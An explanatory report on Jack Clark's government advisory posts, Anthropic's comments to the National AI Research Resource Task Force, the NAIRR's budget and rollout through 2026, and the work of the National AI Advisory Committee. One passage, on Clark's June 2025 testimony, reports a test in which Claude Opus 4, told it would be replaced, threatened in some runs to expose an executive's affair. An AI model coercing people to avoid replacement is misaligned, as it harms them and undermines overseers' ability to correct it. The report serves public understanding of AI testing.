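# Jack Clark's government advisory roles and the National AI Research Resource

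## Which advisory posts Jack Clark has held

Since 2018, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has sat on public bodies that advise governments on AI. These include expert groups of two intergovernmental bodies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). He joined the US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in 2022. In July 2026 he joined a commission on AI convened by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

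During part of the same period, the US government was planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), shared infrastructure to give researchers and students computing power, data, tools and support. Clark was not a member of the task force that drew up the plan between June 2021 and January 2023. Anthropic submitted two written comments on the project, and Clark discussed it in testimony to Congress.

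Before moving into policy, Clark was a journalist who wrote about supercomputers and neural networks for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek, according to the AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. He joined the AI company OpenAI in 2016, became its policy director, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. He was Anthropic's head of policy until March 2026, when he became head of public benefit and took charge of the Anthropic Institute, the company's think tank on the effects of AI on society. Every advisory body he has sat on listed his affiliation as OpenAI or, later, Anthropic, so he was always advising governments about the industry that employed him.

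### What an advisory appointment is

A US federal advisory committee is a body of appointed members that advises the government in public but has no power to carry out its advice. The NAIRR Task Force, which planned the NAIRR, was one. According to its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the members held eleven public meetings, would not carry out their own recommendations, and would finish work within 90 days of submitting the report. Members do control the text of their reports. The Task Force devoted one meeting in May 2022 to voting on its interim report and another in January 2023 to voting on the final one, with no outside speakers at either.

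The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed NAIAC members from among public nominees to three-year terms, and the Secretary could reappoint them for a second consecutive term.

Clark has also spoken to officials as a witness and a briefer, roles that gave him no vote on a committee's recommendations. He testified before the House Science Committee at a hearing on the societal and ethical implications of AI while he was a non-resident fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In July 2023, he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI.

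Anyone can send a written comment when a US agency issues a request for information, which is a public call for comments on a plan. The Task Force received 84 responses to its first request and 24 to its second, from senders including NASA, Google and private individuals. Committee members have a formal standing that commenters lack, but a good comment may influence a committee more than a silent member does, so a person's role alone doesn't show how much influence they had.

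A member's position in the international groups is similar to one on a federal advisory committee. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) explains that member countries designated the experts, or international institutions recommended them, and that the experts then "act with full independence". It also states that its contents are the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily those of their employers. So although GPAI listed Clark under his company's name, he was not formally speaking for the company.

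### The posts and their dates

Clark's first advisory post was at the OECD. In 2018 the organisation's digital economy committee formed an informal expert group to do the groundwork for a set of AI principles, according to the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024). The group's proposal became the basis of the OECD AI Principles of May 2019. Most of the group's members came from national delegations or from recognised business, labour, civil society and technical bodies, but the OECD list of participants lists Clark as policy director of OpenAI and one of thirteen "invited experts".

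The OECD then agreed in July 2019 to set up a standing pool of outside specialists, the OECD.AI Network of Experts, which first met in early 2020. Clark co-chaired two of its groups. One produced a framework for classifying AI systems, in which the OECD (2022) thanks him as co-chair with Marko Grobelnik of Slovenia's Jozef Stefan Institute and Dewey Murdick of CSET. The group's meetings are listed in the acknowledgements as running from February 2020 to "December 2022", ten months after the report came out. The end date should probably be December 2021, since the same passage dates the work to 2020 and 2021.

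The other group dealt with compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. The OECD created it in late 2020. It is less clear when Clark became a co-chair. The group's page names two former co-chairs, so he may not have held the role from the start, and it describes him as a co-founder of Anthropic, so the description dates from 2021 or later. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* also lists Clark and Keith Strier of the chip company Nvidia as co-chairs, but names a different British official as the third. Another OECD page, *Jack Clark*, lists him in an Expert Group on AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience but gives no dates.

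Clark belonged to GPAI's working group on responsible AI and appears in its membership lists for November 2020, 2021 and 2022. The 2020 list gives his affiliation as OpenAI. GPAI (2021) does too, although he had left by then. The 2021 report also mistakenly prints the list under the heading of GPAI's data governance group, but the co-chairs it names are those of the responsible AI group. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) correctly lists Clark at Anthropic.

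The Commerce Department named Clark among NAIAC's first 27 members, together with Strier, his fellow co-chair at the OECD. *CCC Council Member David Danks Appointed* (Hunter, 2022), a notice from a US computing research body, dates the announcement to 14 April 2022. A full first term would have taken Clark to April 2025, but it is not certain when his membership ended.

Clark's newest post is on the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Axios reported Clark's membership on 1 July 2026 in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, and ITEdgeNews lists him as a founding member. Munga (2026) writes in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* that the commission launched on 2 July and has forty members. It first met later that month, at the ITU's annual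 AI summit.

| Body | Clark's capacity | Dates | Source | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Expert Group on AI | Invited expert (OpenAI) | 2018–2019 | OECD list of participants; OECD guidelines | The months in which he joined and left |
| OECD working group on AI classification and risk | Co-chair (Anthropic) | Group active 2020–2021 | OECD classification report | When he became co-chair; the group's last meeting |
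| OECD expert group on AI compute and climate | Co-chair (Anthropic) | Group formed late 2020 | OECD group page | When he started and stopped |
| OECD expert group on AI compute, efficiency and resilience | Listed expert (Anthropic) | Undated | OECD profile, biography out of date | Both dates |
| GPAI working group on responsible AI | Expert member (OpenAI, then Anthropic) | On the lists of November 2020, 2021 and 2022 | GPAI 2020; GPAI 2021, affiliation out of date; GPAI 2022 | When he left |
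| NAIAC | Member (Anthropic) | From 14 April 2022 | U.S. Department of Commerce; Hunter for the date | When he left |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Founding commissioner (Anthropic) | From July 2026 | ITEdgeNews; AI for Good Global Commission | Launch on 1 or 2 July |

Biography pages are a poor guide to what Clark does now. The OECD profile calls him a co-founder of Anthropic at the top but OpenAI's policy director in the text below. *Jack Clark*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls him a former policy director of OpenAI and does not mention Anthropic. ITIF, another Washington think tank, has an undated page, also titled *Jack Clark*, that presents his GPAI and OECD compute roles as current. The readership figures for his newsletter, Import AI, suggest a rough order for the pages. The OECD profile and CNAS biography give more than 10,000 readers. The ITIF biography gives more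 than 25,000, as does the OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker's biography from 2022. The AI for Good commission's page gives more than 100,000.

These biographies also prominently mention the AI Index, which Clark co-chaired. The Index publishes a yearly report of data on AI, intended partly for policymakers. It is part of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, so a seat on its steering committee is not a government appointment.

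### The 2020 Act and the NAIRR Task Force

Congress provided for both NAIAC and the NAIRR Task Force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of that year's defence authorisation law. The act required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to set up the task force, in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), solely to produce a roadmap for the NAIRR. It also required the Secretary of Commerce to create NAIAC, which has a far wider remit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists the committee's topics, including American competitiveness in AI, the state of the science, the workforce, legal rights, international cooperation and the balance of funding across the federal AI initiative.

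When the White House announced the Task Force in June 2021, it also promised NAIAC "in the coming weeks". The Commerce Department named the committee's 27 members ten months later. None of them had sat on the Task Force, although both bodies included people from Google, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego.

The June 2021 announcement names twelve Task Force members:

- **Government:** Lynne Parker of OSTP and Erwin Gianchandani of NSF, who were the co-chairs, with Frederick Streitz of the Department of Energy and Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
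- **Universities:** Julia Lane, Fei-Fei Li, Michael Norman and Dan Stanzione.
- **Private organisations:** Daniela Braga of DefinedCrowd, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Andrew Moore of Google, and Mark Dean, who had retired from IBM and the University of Tennessee.

Neither Clark nor anyone else from Anthropic is among them.

He did not join later either. The final report's membership page lists fourteen names, and the two additions are replacement co-chairs. Manish Parashar took over NSF's seat in October 2021, and Tess deBlanc-Knowles took over OSTP's in August 2022. The ten members who were not co-chairs are the ones the White House announced at the start.

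Clark could still have advised the Task Force without being a member, but he is not on either list of outside advisers in its final report. One appendix names about fifty people who briefed the members over eight meetings, and another names twenty experts whom members consulted. The report does name two people who worked on the OECD classification framework. Karine Perset of the OECD, who led the drafting of the framework, briefed the Task Force on international perspectives in July 2022, and Tabassi, a Task Force member, had contributed to it. This is only weak evidence that any of Clark's ideas or work reached the Task Force through them.

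In June 2022 the Task Force held a public listening session that 48 people attended, eight of whom spoke. The report's appendix on the session lists their types of affiliation but not their names, so it is unclear whether Clark was there. Attending would not have made him a member, a briefer or a consulted expert.

Anthropic appears in the report's two appendices that list written comments. The company responded to the first request for information, which covered the design of the NAIRR and closed on 1 October 2021. It also responded to the Task Force's request for comments on its interim report, which was open from 25 May to 30 June 2022.

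## The National AI Research Resource Task Force and what Anthropic asked of it

### The problem and the plan

By 2021, few university researchers could afford to build AI systems like those of the leading companies. The NAIRR Task Force found that computing power and data had become concentrated in large companies, well-funded universities and national laboratories, and that researchers were leaving universities for a handful of companies as a result. It cited an estimate that training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns from data, cost about $1.6 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Anthropic told the Task Force that it had several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, for each researcher. In academic labs, several researchers sometimes shared one GPU.

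Congress had asked whether a shared public resource was feasible and advisable, and the Task Force concluded that it was both. It proposed that federal agencies pay universities, national laboratories and companies to supply computing, data and training, rather than create a single government computing centre. Researchers would access all of these resources through one website.

Most Task Force members wanted NSF to be the NAIRR's administrative home. NSF would fund an independent organisation, the Operating Entity, to coordinate the suppliers and support users. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set strategy, because the Task Force worried that a single agency would focus on its own mission and neglect researchers funded by other agencies.

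The NAIRR would have two zones with different security rules. NAIRR-Open would be for ordinary research and teaching, and NAIRR-Secure would be for confidential material such as health data and restricted government statistics. The main users would be US researchers and students at universities, non-profits and public agencies, plus small businesses with certain federal grants. A teacher could get about $1,000 worth of computing for a class after a short staff check, while larger projects would go to a panel of expert reviewers.

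The plan had four phases. In the first year, Congress would provide the money and officials would choose the Operating Entity. The Operating Entity would then hire staff, write policies and build the website. The NAIRR would open to researchers within 21 months of the programme's launch and reach steady operation by the fourth year. The Task Force also suggested a pilot that would give researchers access to existing computers in the meantime.

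### The $2.6 billion budget

The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The individual lines add up to $2.65 billion:

- **Resources:** $2.25 billion, or $375 million a year, for computing, data, software and training. Agencies would invest $750 million every two years in resources that last six years, so they would replace about a third of the total each time.
- **Operations:** $55–65 million a year for the Operating Entity. The detailed budget gives $70 million in the first year and $60 million in each later year.
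- **Evaluation:** $5 million a year for outside evaluators.

The Task Force based these figures on what one agency had spent on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021. Researchers had asked for more than the agency could supply, and the Task Force calculated that meeting the demand would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or $53,000 each. It then allowed for growth in the field. This method may underestimate demand, since researchers don't usually apply for computing they know they can't get.

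### Anthropic's two comments

Anthropic sent its first comment on 30 September 2021, and it appears among the responses in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and National Science Foundation's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). The second, dated 29 June 2022, appears in the same agencies' *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). Neither comment is signed, so they are evidence of the company's position, not of what Clark personally wrote. Clark is still connected to both, since the first cites a paper he co-wrote and he cited the second in testimony to the Senate.

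In the 2021 comment, Anthropic wrote that a truly competitive NAIRR might have 100,000 GPUs as powerful as Nvidia's A100, then a leading AI chip, and a million ordinary processors. It called this an ideal that the government would probably reach only well into the future. At the time, Australia's national research platform had 640 GPUs. Canada's had 2,610 and could grant researchers only 22% of the GPUs they requested.

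Anthropic wanted about 30% of the NAIRR's capacity in its first year to go to ten or fewer very large projects. These would test whether the NAIRR could handle big experiments, and would let academics reproduce the systems companies were building so that they could criticise them properly. It also wanted 10% of grant money from the second year onward to go to lead researchers who had never had a NAIRR grant.

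Anthropic advised the government to rent computing from several commercial cloud providers instead of building its own cloud, and to also test the Department of Energy's supercomputers. It suspected that researchers would find the supercomputers harder to use, and proposed measuring this before deciding where to invest. Anthropic had found that hardware alone was not enough, and employed several full-time engineers mainly to keep its rented machines stable and usable.

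The Task Force had released its interim report by June 2022, and Anthropic found it too vague and too modest. In its 2022 comment, Anthropic estimated that a 100,000-GPU cluster would cost roughly $4 billion for three years. It asked the Task Force to specify which agencies would pay and how much, survey university departments about their needs, and ideally attach draft legislation to the final report. Anthropic again proposed 30% for very large projects, now with a stricter review of their effects on society. It also wanted a simple first version of the NAIRR that could support at least one experiment using more than 100 AI chips at once.

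The second comment also had much more on testbeds, which are environments, or sets of data and tests, for measuring how well and how safely an AI system works. The interim report had recommended a catalogue of existing testbeds. Anthropic wanted staff to use the catalogue to find what nobody was testing, then fund researchers to fill the gaps. Such work can be cheap. Anthropic cited an estimate that a study of bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute. The low cost is a good argument for testbeds, but it weakens the case for 100,000 GPUs, because a researcher who can already use a large model may need very little computing to study it.

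### How the final report compares

| Anthropic's request | Comment | Task Force's final report | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs | 2021, 2022 | 140–180 million hours on four-GPU machines; no total number of GPUs | Partly |
| About $4 billion over three years | 2022 | About $2.6 billion over six years | No |
| About 30% of capacity for a few very large projects | 2021, 2022 | No reserved share, but at least one machine able to train a trillion-parameter model | Partly |
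| 10% of grant money for new investigators | 2021 | No reserved share; a general aim to bring in under-represented researchers | No |
| Commercial clouds plus Energy Department supercomputers | 2021 | Cloud contracts plus machines at universities and national laboratories | Yes |
| Minimal review for small requests | 2021 | Staff decisions in less than two weeks | Yes |
| A catalogue of testbeds and money for new ones | 2022 | A catalogue and access to testbeds; no specific plan to fund new ones | Partly |
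| A staged start | 2021, 2022 | Four phases and an optional pilot | Yes |
| Named agencies and detailed funding | 2022 | NSF as home and a six-year budget; other funding agencies left open | Partly |
| Draft legislation | 2022 | Draft legislation in an appendix | Yes |

Anthropic's plan works out to about $1.33 billion a year, three times the Task Force's roughly $440 million. The real gap is probably larger, because Anthropic's figure seems to cover only the GPU cluster, while the Task Force budgeted $375 million a year for resources of every kind.

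The two plans were closer in computing power than in money. If the Task Force's target of 140–180 million hours is a yearly figure, as its examples suggest, it would take about 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs running continuously. But the budget would then allow at most $0.50–0.70 per GPU-hour, while Anthropic's estimate comes to about $1.50. The Task Force didn't specify a chip, so it may have had weaker ones in mind; if not, one of the two estimates was far off.

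The final report agrees with Anthropic on several points, but this doesn't show that Anthropic influenced it. The Task Force had more than a hundred written comments and its own members' expertise, and some of the ideas were obvious. The catalogue of testbeds can't have come from the second comment, because the interim report already recommended it. The idea of including draft legislation is more likely to have come from Anthropic, which asked for it to go in an appendix to the final report, where it appeared, but the members could easily have thought of it themselves. The Task Force adopted none of Anthropic's most specific requests, which were the $4 billion, the 30% share and the 10% share.

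### Clark's case to Congress

Clark argued for the NAIRR before the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2022, while the Task Force was still preparing its final report (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2022). He said that universities had run most of the largest AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010. Since then, the compute used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold, and companies now ran the vast majority of them.

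Clark expected companies to stay ahead, but he wanted academics to have enough compute to work close to the frontier, so that they could check the safety of the newest systems and hold the companies accountable. He also wanted to combine the NAIRR with testbeds from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of his examples was medical AI, which may work well at one hospital and badly at another because their equipment and patients differ. With testbeds and shared computing, a local university could test and adapt a system for its own hospital.

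He also argued that the NAIRR would let people outside companies learn about AI governance. Someone would have to decide which large experiments it should run and how to test the resulting systems, and companies mostly make these decisions in private.

Clark returned to the subject before the House Science Committee on 6 February 2024. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2024) estimated that training a frontier system had cost $1–5 million in 2020 and $50–100 million in 2022 and 2023. He thought a $1 billion system was possible towards the end of 2025 or later. His ambition for the NAIRR had also grown, and he now wanted it to help academics "work at the same scale as industry". The Task Force's budget could not have paid for that. Even if the NAIRR had spent its whole $375 million a year on training, it could have paid for only about four to seven systems a year at Clark's 2022–2023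 prices.

In the same testimony he considered a cheaper option, which was for companies to give academics free or subsidised access to their models. Anthropic already did this, and Clark called it "necessary but not sufficient", for three reasons:

- **Money:** Every query costs the company something, and other companies may be less willing to pay for outside research.
- **Training:** Researchers need help to use the models well, which takes up staff time.
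- **Selection:** Anthropic mostly gave access to people working on safety and reliability, because it knew that area. It had no good way to tell whether this was the best use of its models.

The government could solve the first two problems by paying companies for access and training. The third is harder, because a company that decides who may study its models can also decide, even unintentionally, which questions get asked. Clark proposed that the NAIRR bring scientists together to identify the most promising research, and then discuss access with the companies. He also pointed out that the clearest way to learn how to train very large systems was to work for a company, and access to a finished model would not change that.

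### The objection that the NAIRR would strengthen large companies

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, thought the project was a mistake. They argued that, in the short to medium term, the government could get computing on this scale only from the large technology companies, which also controlled many of the tools researchers used. They therefore expected public money meant to reduce those companies' control over AI research to increase it instead, and to make the companies harder to regulate.

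The institutes also thought that the NAIRR's supporters had too narrow an idea of AI research. Lawyers, anthropologists, historians and community groups study how AI affects people, and they don't need huge datasets or supercomputers. The institutes asked the Task Force to recommend against shared computing infrastructure and wanted the money to go to things like scholarships and social research instead.

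Anthropic had partly addressed this concern the day before, in its 2021 comment. It proposed that cloud providers bid openly for contracts, and that the NAIRR use several providers at once and perhaps invite new bids every three to five years. This would stop one provider from capturing the NAIRR, but the AI Now Institute and Data & Society were worried about the dominant companies as a group, and if Amazon, Google and Microsoft competed for a contract, public money would still go to one of them.

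The Task Force's design is a better answer to critics who said the NAIRR had to depend on the big technology companies for its computing. The Task Force called for at least 18 suppliers, capped each award at $200 million and included university and national laboratory computers. The critics were probably wrong, since public institutions already ran large machines. But the Task Force also wanted discounted cloud contracts, so the critics' concern still applies to part of the plan.

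Neither answer addresses whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Clark's argument about accountability is relevant because outsiders can't check some claims about large systems without compute, but it doesn't establish that compute is worth $2.25 billion when social research on AI gets far less.

Task Force members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now, and danah boyd, the founder of Data & Society, briefed them in December 2021. The Task Force still recommended the NAIRR, with an ethics board and protections for privacy and civil rights.

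### The pilot and the NAIRR in 2026

NSF launched a pilot of the NAIRR in January 2024, a year after the final report. Anthropic, which had urged the government to build the resource, was one of 25 non-governmental partners, according to Clark, and gave researchers access to its models for work on climate change. Anthropic also endorsed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law. Congress did not pass the bill before its term ended in January 2025.

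The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026). NSF had begun looking for a permanent operator in September 2025 with *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (National Science Foundation, 2025). Proposals were due on 4 February 2026, after the pilot's original end date.

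The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the award and will run the new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that NSF will pay $35 million over five years. The Operations Center will coordinate suppliers, run the NAIRR website and support users, which is much the same job the Task Force gave the Operating Entity. The Task Force had expected officials to choose an operator within a year of its report, but they took more than three and a half years. It had also budgeted about $60 million a year for the work, while NSF is paying an average of $7 million a year.

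Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas centre, was a member of the Task Force, and Frank Würthwein, who leads the Operations Center, briefed its members in August 2021. The choice of two university centres counts against the prediction that large technology companies would control the NAIRR. But companies still matter a great deal to it. The National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* reports more than 25 private-sector partners. If their contributions are voluntary, the NAIRR has the same weakness that Clark saw in company access, because a partner can decide to stop contributing.

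The NAIRR is also reaching far fewer people than the Task Force planned. Bruch says the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. MeriTalk reports NSF's count of more than 800 research projects and "thousands of innovators and students". The Task Force aimed to provide enough computing for 50,000 researchers and students when the NAIRR opened, and for 150,000 at full capacity.

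NSF is also expanding access through a $100 million programme of regional AI computing hubs, launched in August 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). The programme will support ten hubs at first and encourage them to connect with national AI resources. The National Science Foundation's *New NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs* describes the hubs as regional partnerships that include state and local governments. The $100 million for the hubs and the $35 million for the Operations Center add up to less than a third of what the Task Force wanted to spend in a single year, though they are not the whole public cost of the NAIRR, because federal and university computing centres also supply resources to it.

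## The National AI Advisory Committee

Clark was a member of NAIAC, whereas he could only try to persuade the NAIRR Task Force from outside. NAIAC advised the president on AI policy in general, including how the government should test AI systems and what it should do about the risks of advanced ones. He was already a member when he testified to the Senate about the NAIRR in September 2022.

### How the committee worked

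The law gave NAIAC thirteen topics to advise on. According to NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023), they included progress towards artificial general intelligence and whether the government was dealing adequately with safety, security and ethics. The advice went to the president and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinated federal work on AI. NAIAC also had to report to Congress at least once every three years. NIST ran the committee day to day.

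The Secretary of Commerce chose the members after consulting OSTP, the Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State. The committee and its law enforcement subcommittee received 487 nominations. Members were unpaid, and candidates had to pass a security and conflict-of-interest review.

Small working groups drafted the advice, and the full committee then discussed and approved it. NAIAC presented its first report as the consensus of its members, but added that it might not reflect each member's full opinion. Clark's membership therefore doesn't show that he agreed with everything in the report or wrote any of it.

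### What Clark did on NAIAC

NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025), a January 2025 copy of the committee's web page, gives Clark's term as April 2022 to April 2025. The copy predates the end of the term, so it shows only when he was due to leave. He listed only his Anthropic titles in his June 2025 testimony to Congress, which is weak evidence that he had left by then.

In the first year, Clark served on two working groups, one on research and development and the other on US competitiveness and how the government organised its AI work. NAIAC later rearranged its groups, and Clark joined AI Futures, which covered preparedness, opportunities and competitiveness. Four of the group's six members, including Clark, worked for companies.

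Clark also signed a short personal statement in the first-year report, on the theme "You can't manage what you can't measure." He explained that when people at AI companies notice a strange trait in a model, they try to turn it into a number and then test their systems against it repeatedly. He thought policymakers needed to be able to measure the AI industry in the same way, and that much of the committee's advice would help them do it.

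That statement is the best evidence of what Clark himself thought, and it is only a few paragraphs long. NAIAC's main reports don't record who argued for what. Anything he said in meetings would be in the minutes and recordings, which the committee put online.

### Research infrastructure, measurement and NIST

NAIAC's first-year report came out in May 2023 with 24 recommended actions, including building the NAIRR according to the Task Force's plan. NAIAC warned against giving industry even more power in the process, and strongly supported the plan to use many suppliers. Data & Society had raised much the same concern when it opposed the NAIRR in 2021. Its executive director, Janet Haven, was in the research working group with Clark, so the warning may have come from her.

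NAIAC also wanted an AI Research and Innovation Observatory that would label federal spending on AI consistently, follow research in industry and abroad, look for neglected areas, and report at least every three years. NAIAC pointed to Stanford's AI Index, which Clark had co-chaired, as a similar effort, but wanted something with the government's authority and broader view. The observatory fits Clark's statement better than anything else in the report, so he probably supported it, but any of the eight other people in the research group could have proposed it.

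Two more recommendations concerned NIST. In January 2023 the agency had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NAIAC wanted at least three federal agencies to try it and report back within a year. It also thought NIST had too little money for its AI work, including the testbeds Clark had asked the Senate for.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 did several things NAIAC had asked for. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists government actions up to May 2024 that the committee saw as matching its advice. The table covers the advice most relevant to research, testing and federal leadership on AI.

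| NAIAC's advice | Date | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the NAIRR plan | May 2023 | The October 2023 order called for a pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024 |
| Have at least three agencies try NIST's risk framework | May 2023 | The order called on a range of agencies to adopt it |
| Put a senior AI official in each agency | May 2023 | The order required chief AI officers |
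| Create a White House council on emerging technology | May 2023 | The order created a council for AI only |
| Fund NIST's AI work properly | May 2023 | No match listed by NAIAC |
| Create an AI observatory | May 2023 | No match listed by NAIAC |
| Set up a rapid response team for AI | October 2023 | No match listed by NAIAC |
| Pilot a system for reporting harm from AI | November 2023 | No match listed by NAIAC |
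| Set up an AI Safety Institute in NIST | December 2023 | NIST had launched it the month before |
| Develop broad safety tests and fund the research behind them | May 2024 | NIST later worked with companies on testing for national security risks, a narrower task |

These matches are weak evidence of influence. The order described the NAIRR pilot as consistent with the Task Force's recommendations, and NAIAC had only endorsed the Task Force's plan. Other bodies had already proposed a technology council in the White House. The committee also listed no success for its recommendations on the observatory or NIST's funding, which were probably the two closest to Clark's statement.

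President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, although the NAIRR pilot continued.

### Testing and the risks of advanced models

From the summer of 2023, NAIAC published shorter papers instead of saving its advice for a yearly report. Its *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposed a rapid response team run by several agencies and modelled on the government's existing arrangements for cybersecurity. The team would monitor risks and work with companies and universities. A month later NAIAC proposed that developers, businesses and ordinary users should be able to report harm caused by released AI systems. The response team could use these reports to learn about problems.

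NAIAC was more cautious about existential risk, the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In October 2023 it said that arguments about this risk should not distract from the harm AI was already causing, or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. It still took severe risks seriously. A separate paper that month covered malicious use and people getting around safety measures, and NAIAC had recommended research on new kinds of risk, including existential ones, in its first-year report.

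NIST launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023), dated that December, supported the government's decision and stressed that the institute needed its funding quickly. NAIAC's second-year report marked this recommendation as implemented, but the paper can't have given NIST the idea for the institute.

NAIAC's most detailed advice on testing came in May 2024, after a public meeting with fifteen outside experts, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but nobody from Anthropic. *AI Safety* (2024) argued that testing a model on its own isn't enough, because safety also depends on who uses it, for what, and how well the organisations around it work. A model can work as designed and still help someone write convincing phishing emails. NAIAC cited a finding that 86% of generative AI evaluations covered only what the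 system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society.

NAIAC therefore wanted the institute to cover simple automated decision systems as well as the most advanced models, and current harms as well as future ones. It also wanted much more public money for safety research, because this made up only about 2% of published work on AI. It called the evidence for catastrophic risks largely speculative at that point, but still considered preparing for them part of AI safety.

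Clark is not one of the paper's six named contributors. A quorum of the committee approved it, but the paper doesn't name the members who took part, so it can't be used as evidence of his views.

### Clark's testimony in June 2025

Clark gave his own view of government testing to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) argued that the US could build powerful AI before China but also had to make it safe. He thought such systems might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for stronger export controls on advanced chips, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, and more money for the government to test models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, would do the testing.

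He wanted CAISI to test for misuse, such as using a model to make a biological weapon, and for models doing things their developers never intended. His example of the second was an experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that it was an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in tests, but that this was an extreme setup and Anthropic had not seen such behavior in the real world.

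Clark supported his case for testing with Anthropic's results on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On some of Anthropic's tests, the updated R1 was about six months behind the best American models, though some public tests had suggested it was close to them. It was also much more willing to help with dangerous requests. It refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's, which is a good reason to have a public agency run such tests.

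NAIAC and Clark agreed that NIST should do this work and needed more money for it. They differed about what to test. Clark concentrated on advanced models and national security, probably partly because he was speaking to a committee about China, while NAIAC also cared about bias, simpler systems and effects on society.

NAIAC and Clark also differed on secrecy. In its first-year report, NAIAC recommended clear, repeatable tests and standard reference data, developed with a wide range of people. Clark wanted some national security tests kept private so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Each approach suits a different purpose. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system needs tests it can repeat, but publishing every question in a biological weapons test would make it easier to game and might itself be dangerous.

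Neither of them proposed requiring companies to pass a government test before releasing a model. Anthropic had signed a voluntary testing agreement with NIST in August 2024, and Clark emphasised that the company still decided whether and when to release its systems. He also acknowledged that some risks are hard to find by testing, and concluded that the public has to be able to trust developers. For anyone who doesn't already trust them, that is a reason to want stronger outside checks than a voluntary agreement.

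### Company executives on the committee

Of the 26 members listed in the first-year report, twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. Another ran BSA, a trade association for software companies, seven were from universities, and six were from non-profits and a trade union body. Half the committee therefore worked for or represented companies whose profits its advice could affect. In October 2023, for example, NAIAC urged every federal agency to make buying AI a priority. Anthropic later sold AI to the government, and in his 2025 testimony Clark asked for rules that would let agencies buy directly from AI labs.

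NAIAC members were special government employees, which made them subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. They had to stay out of discussions and votes on matters in which they or their employer had a financial interest, unless an exception applied or they had a waiver. They also had to disclose their finances, and registered lobbyists couldn't join.

The rules deal well with the risk that a member might steer a contract to their own company, but they are less convincing on general policy. If the government had applied them strictly, Clark might have had to stay out of most discussions about testing advanced models, because that testing affects Anthropic. The first-year report sets out the rules but doesn't mention any member standing aside or receiving a waiver, so it is hard to tell how they worked in practice. The ban on registered lobbyists also didn't cover a company's head of policy.

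The mix of members is a better safeguard, because it let critics of the industry argue from inside the committee. *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), written by four members, said the US should put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns". It called the first-year report inadequate on this point and urged Congress to pass new laws, starting with data privacy. Liz O'Sullivan ran an AI company herself, so the four didn't simply represent the non-industry half of the committee.

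The four also asked for much more public involvement, as the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP, 2023) had done from outside the committee. NAIAC went from three public meetings in its first year to roughly one a month in its second, and heard from civil rights groups and unions. Haven became a co-chair of the working group that helped write the May 2024 paper on safety. Although four of that paper's six contributors worked for companies, it called for closer scrutiny of how companies' systems affect people.

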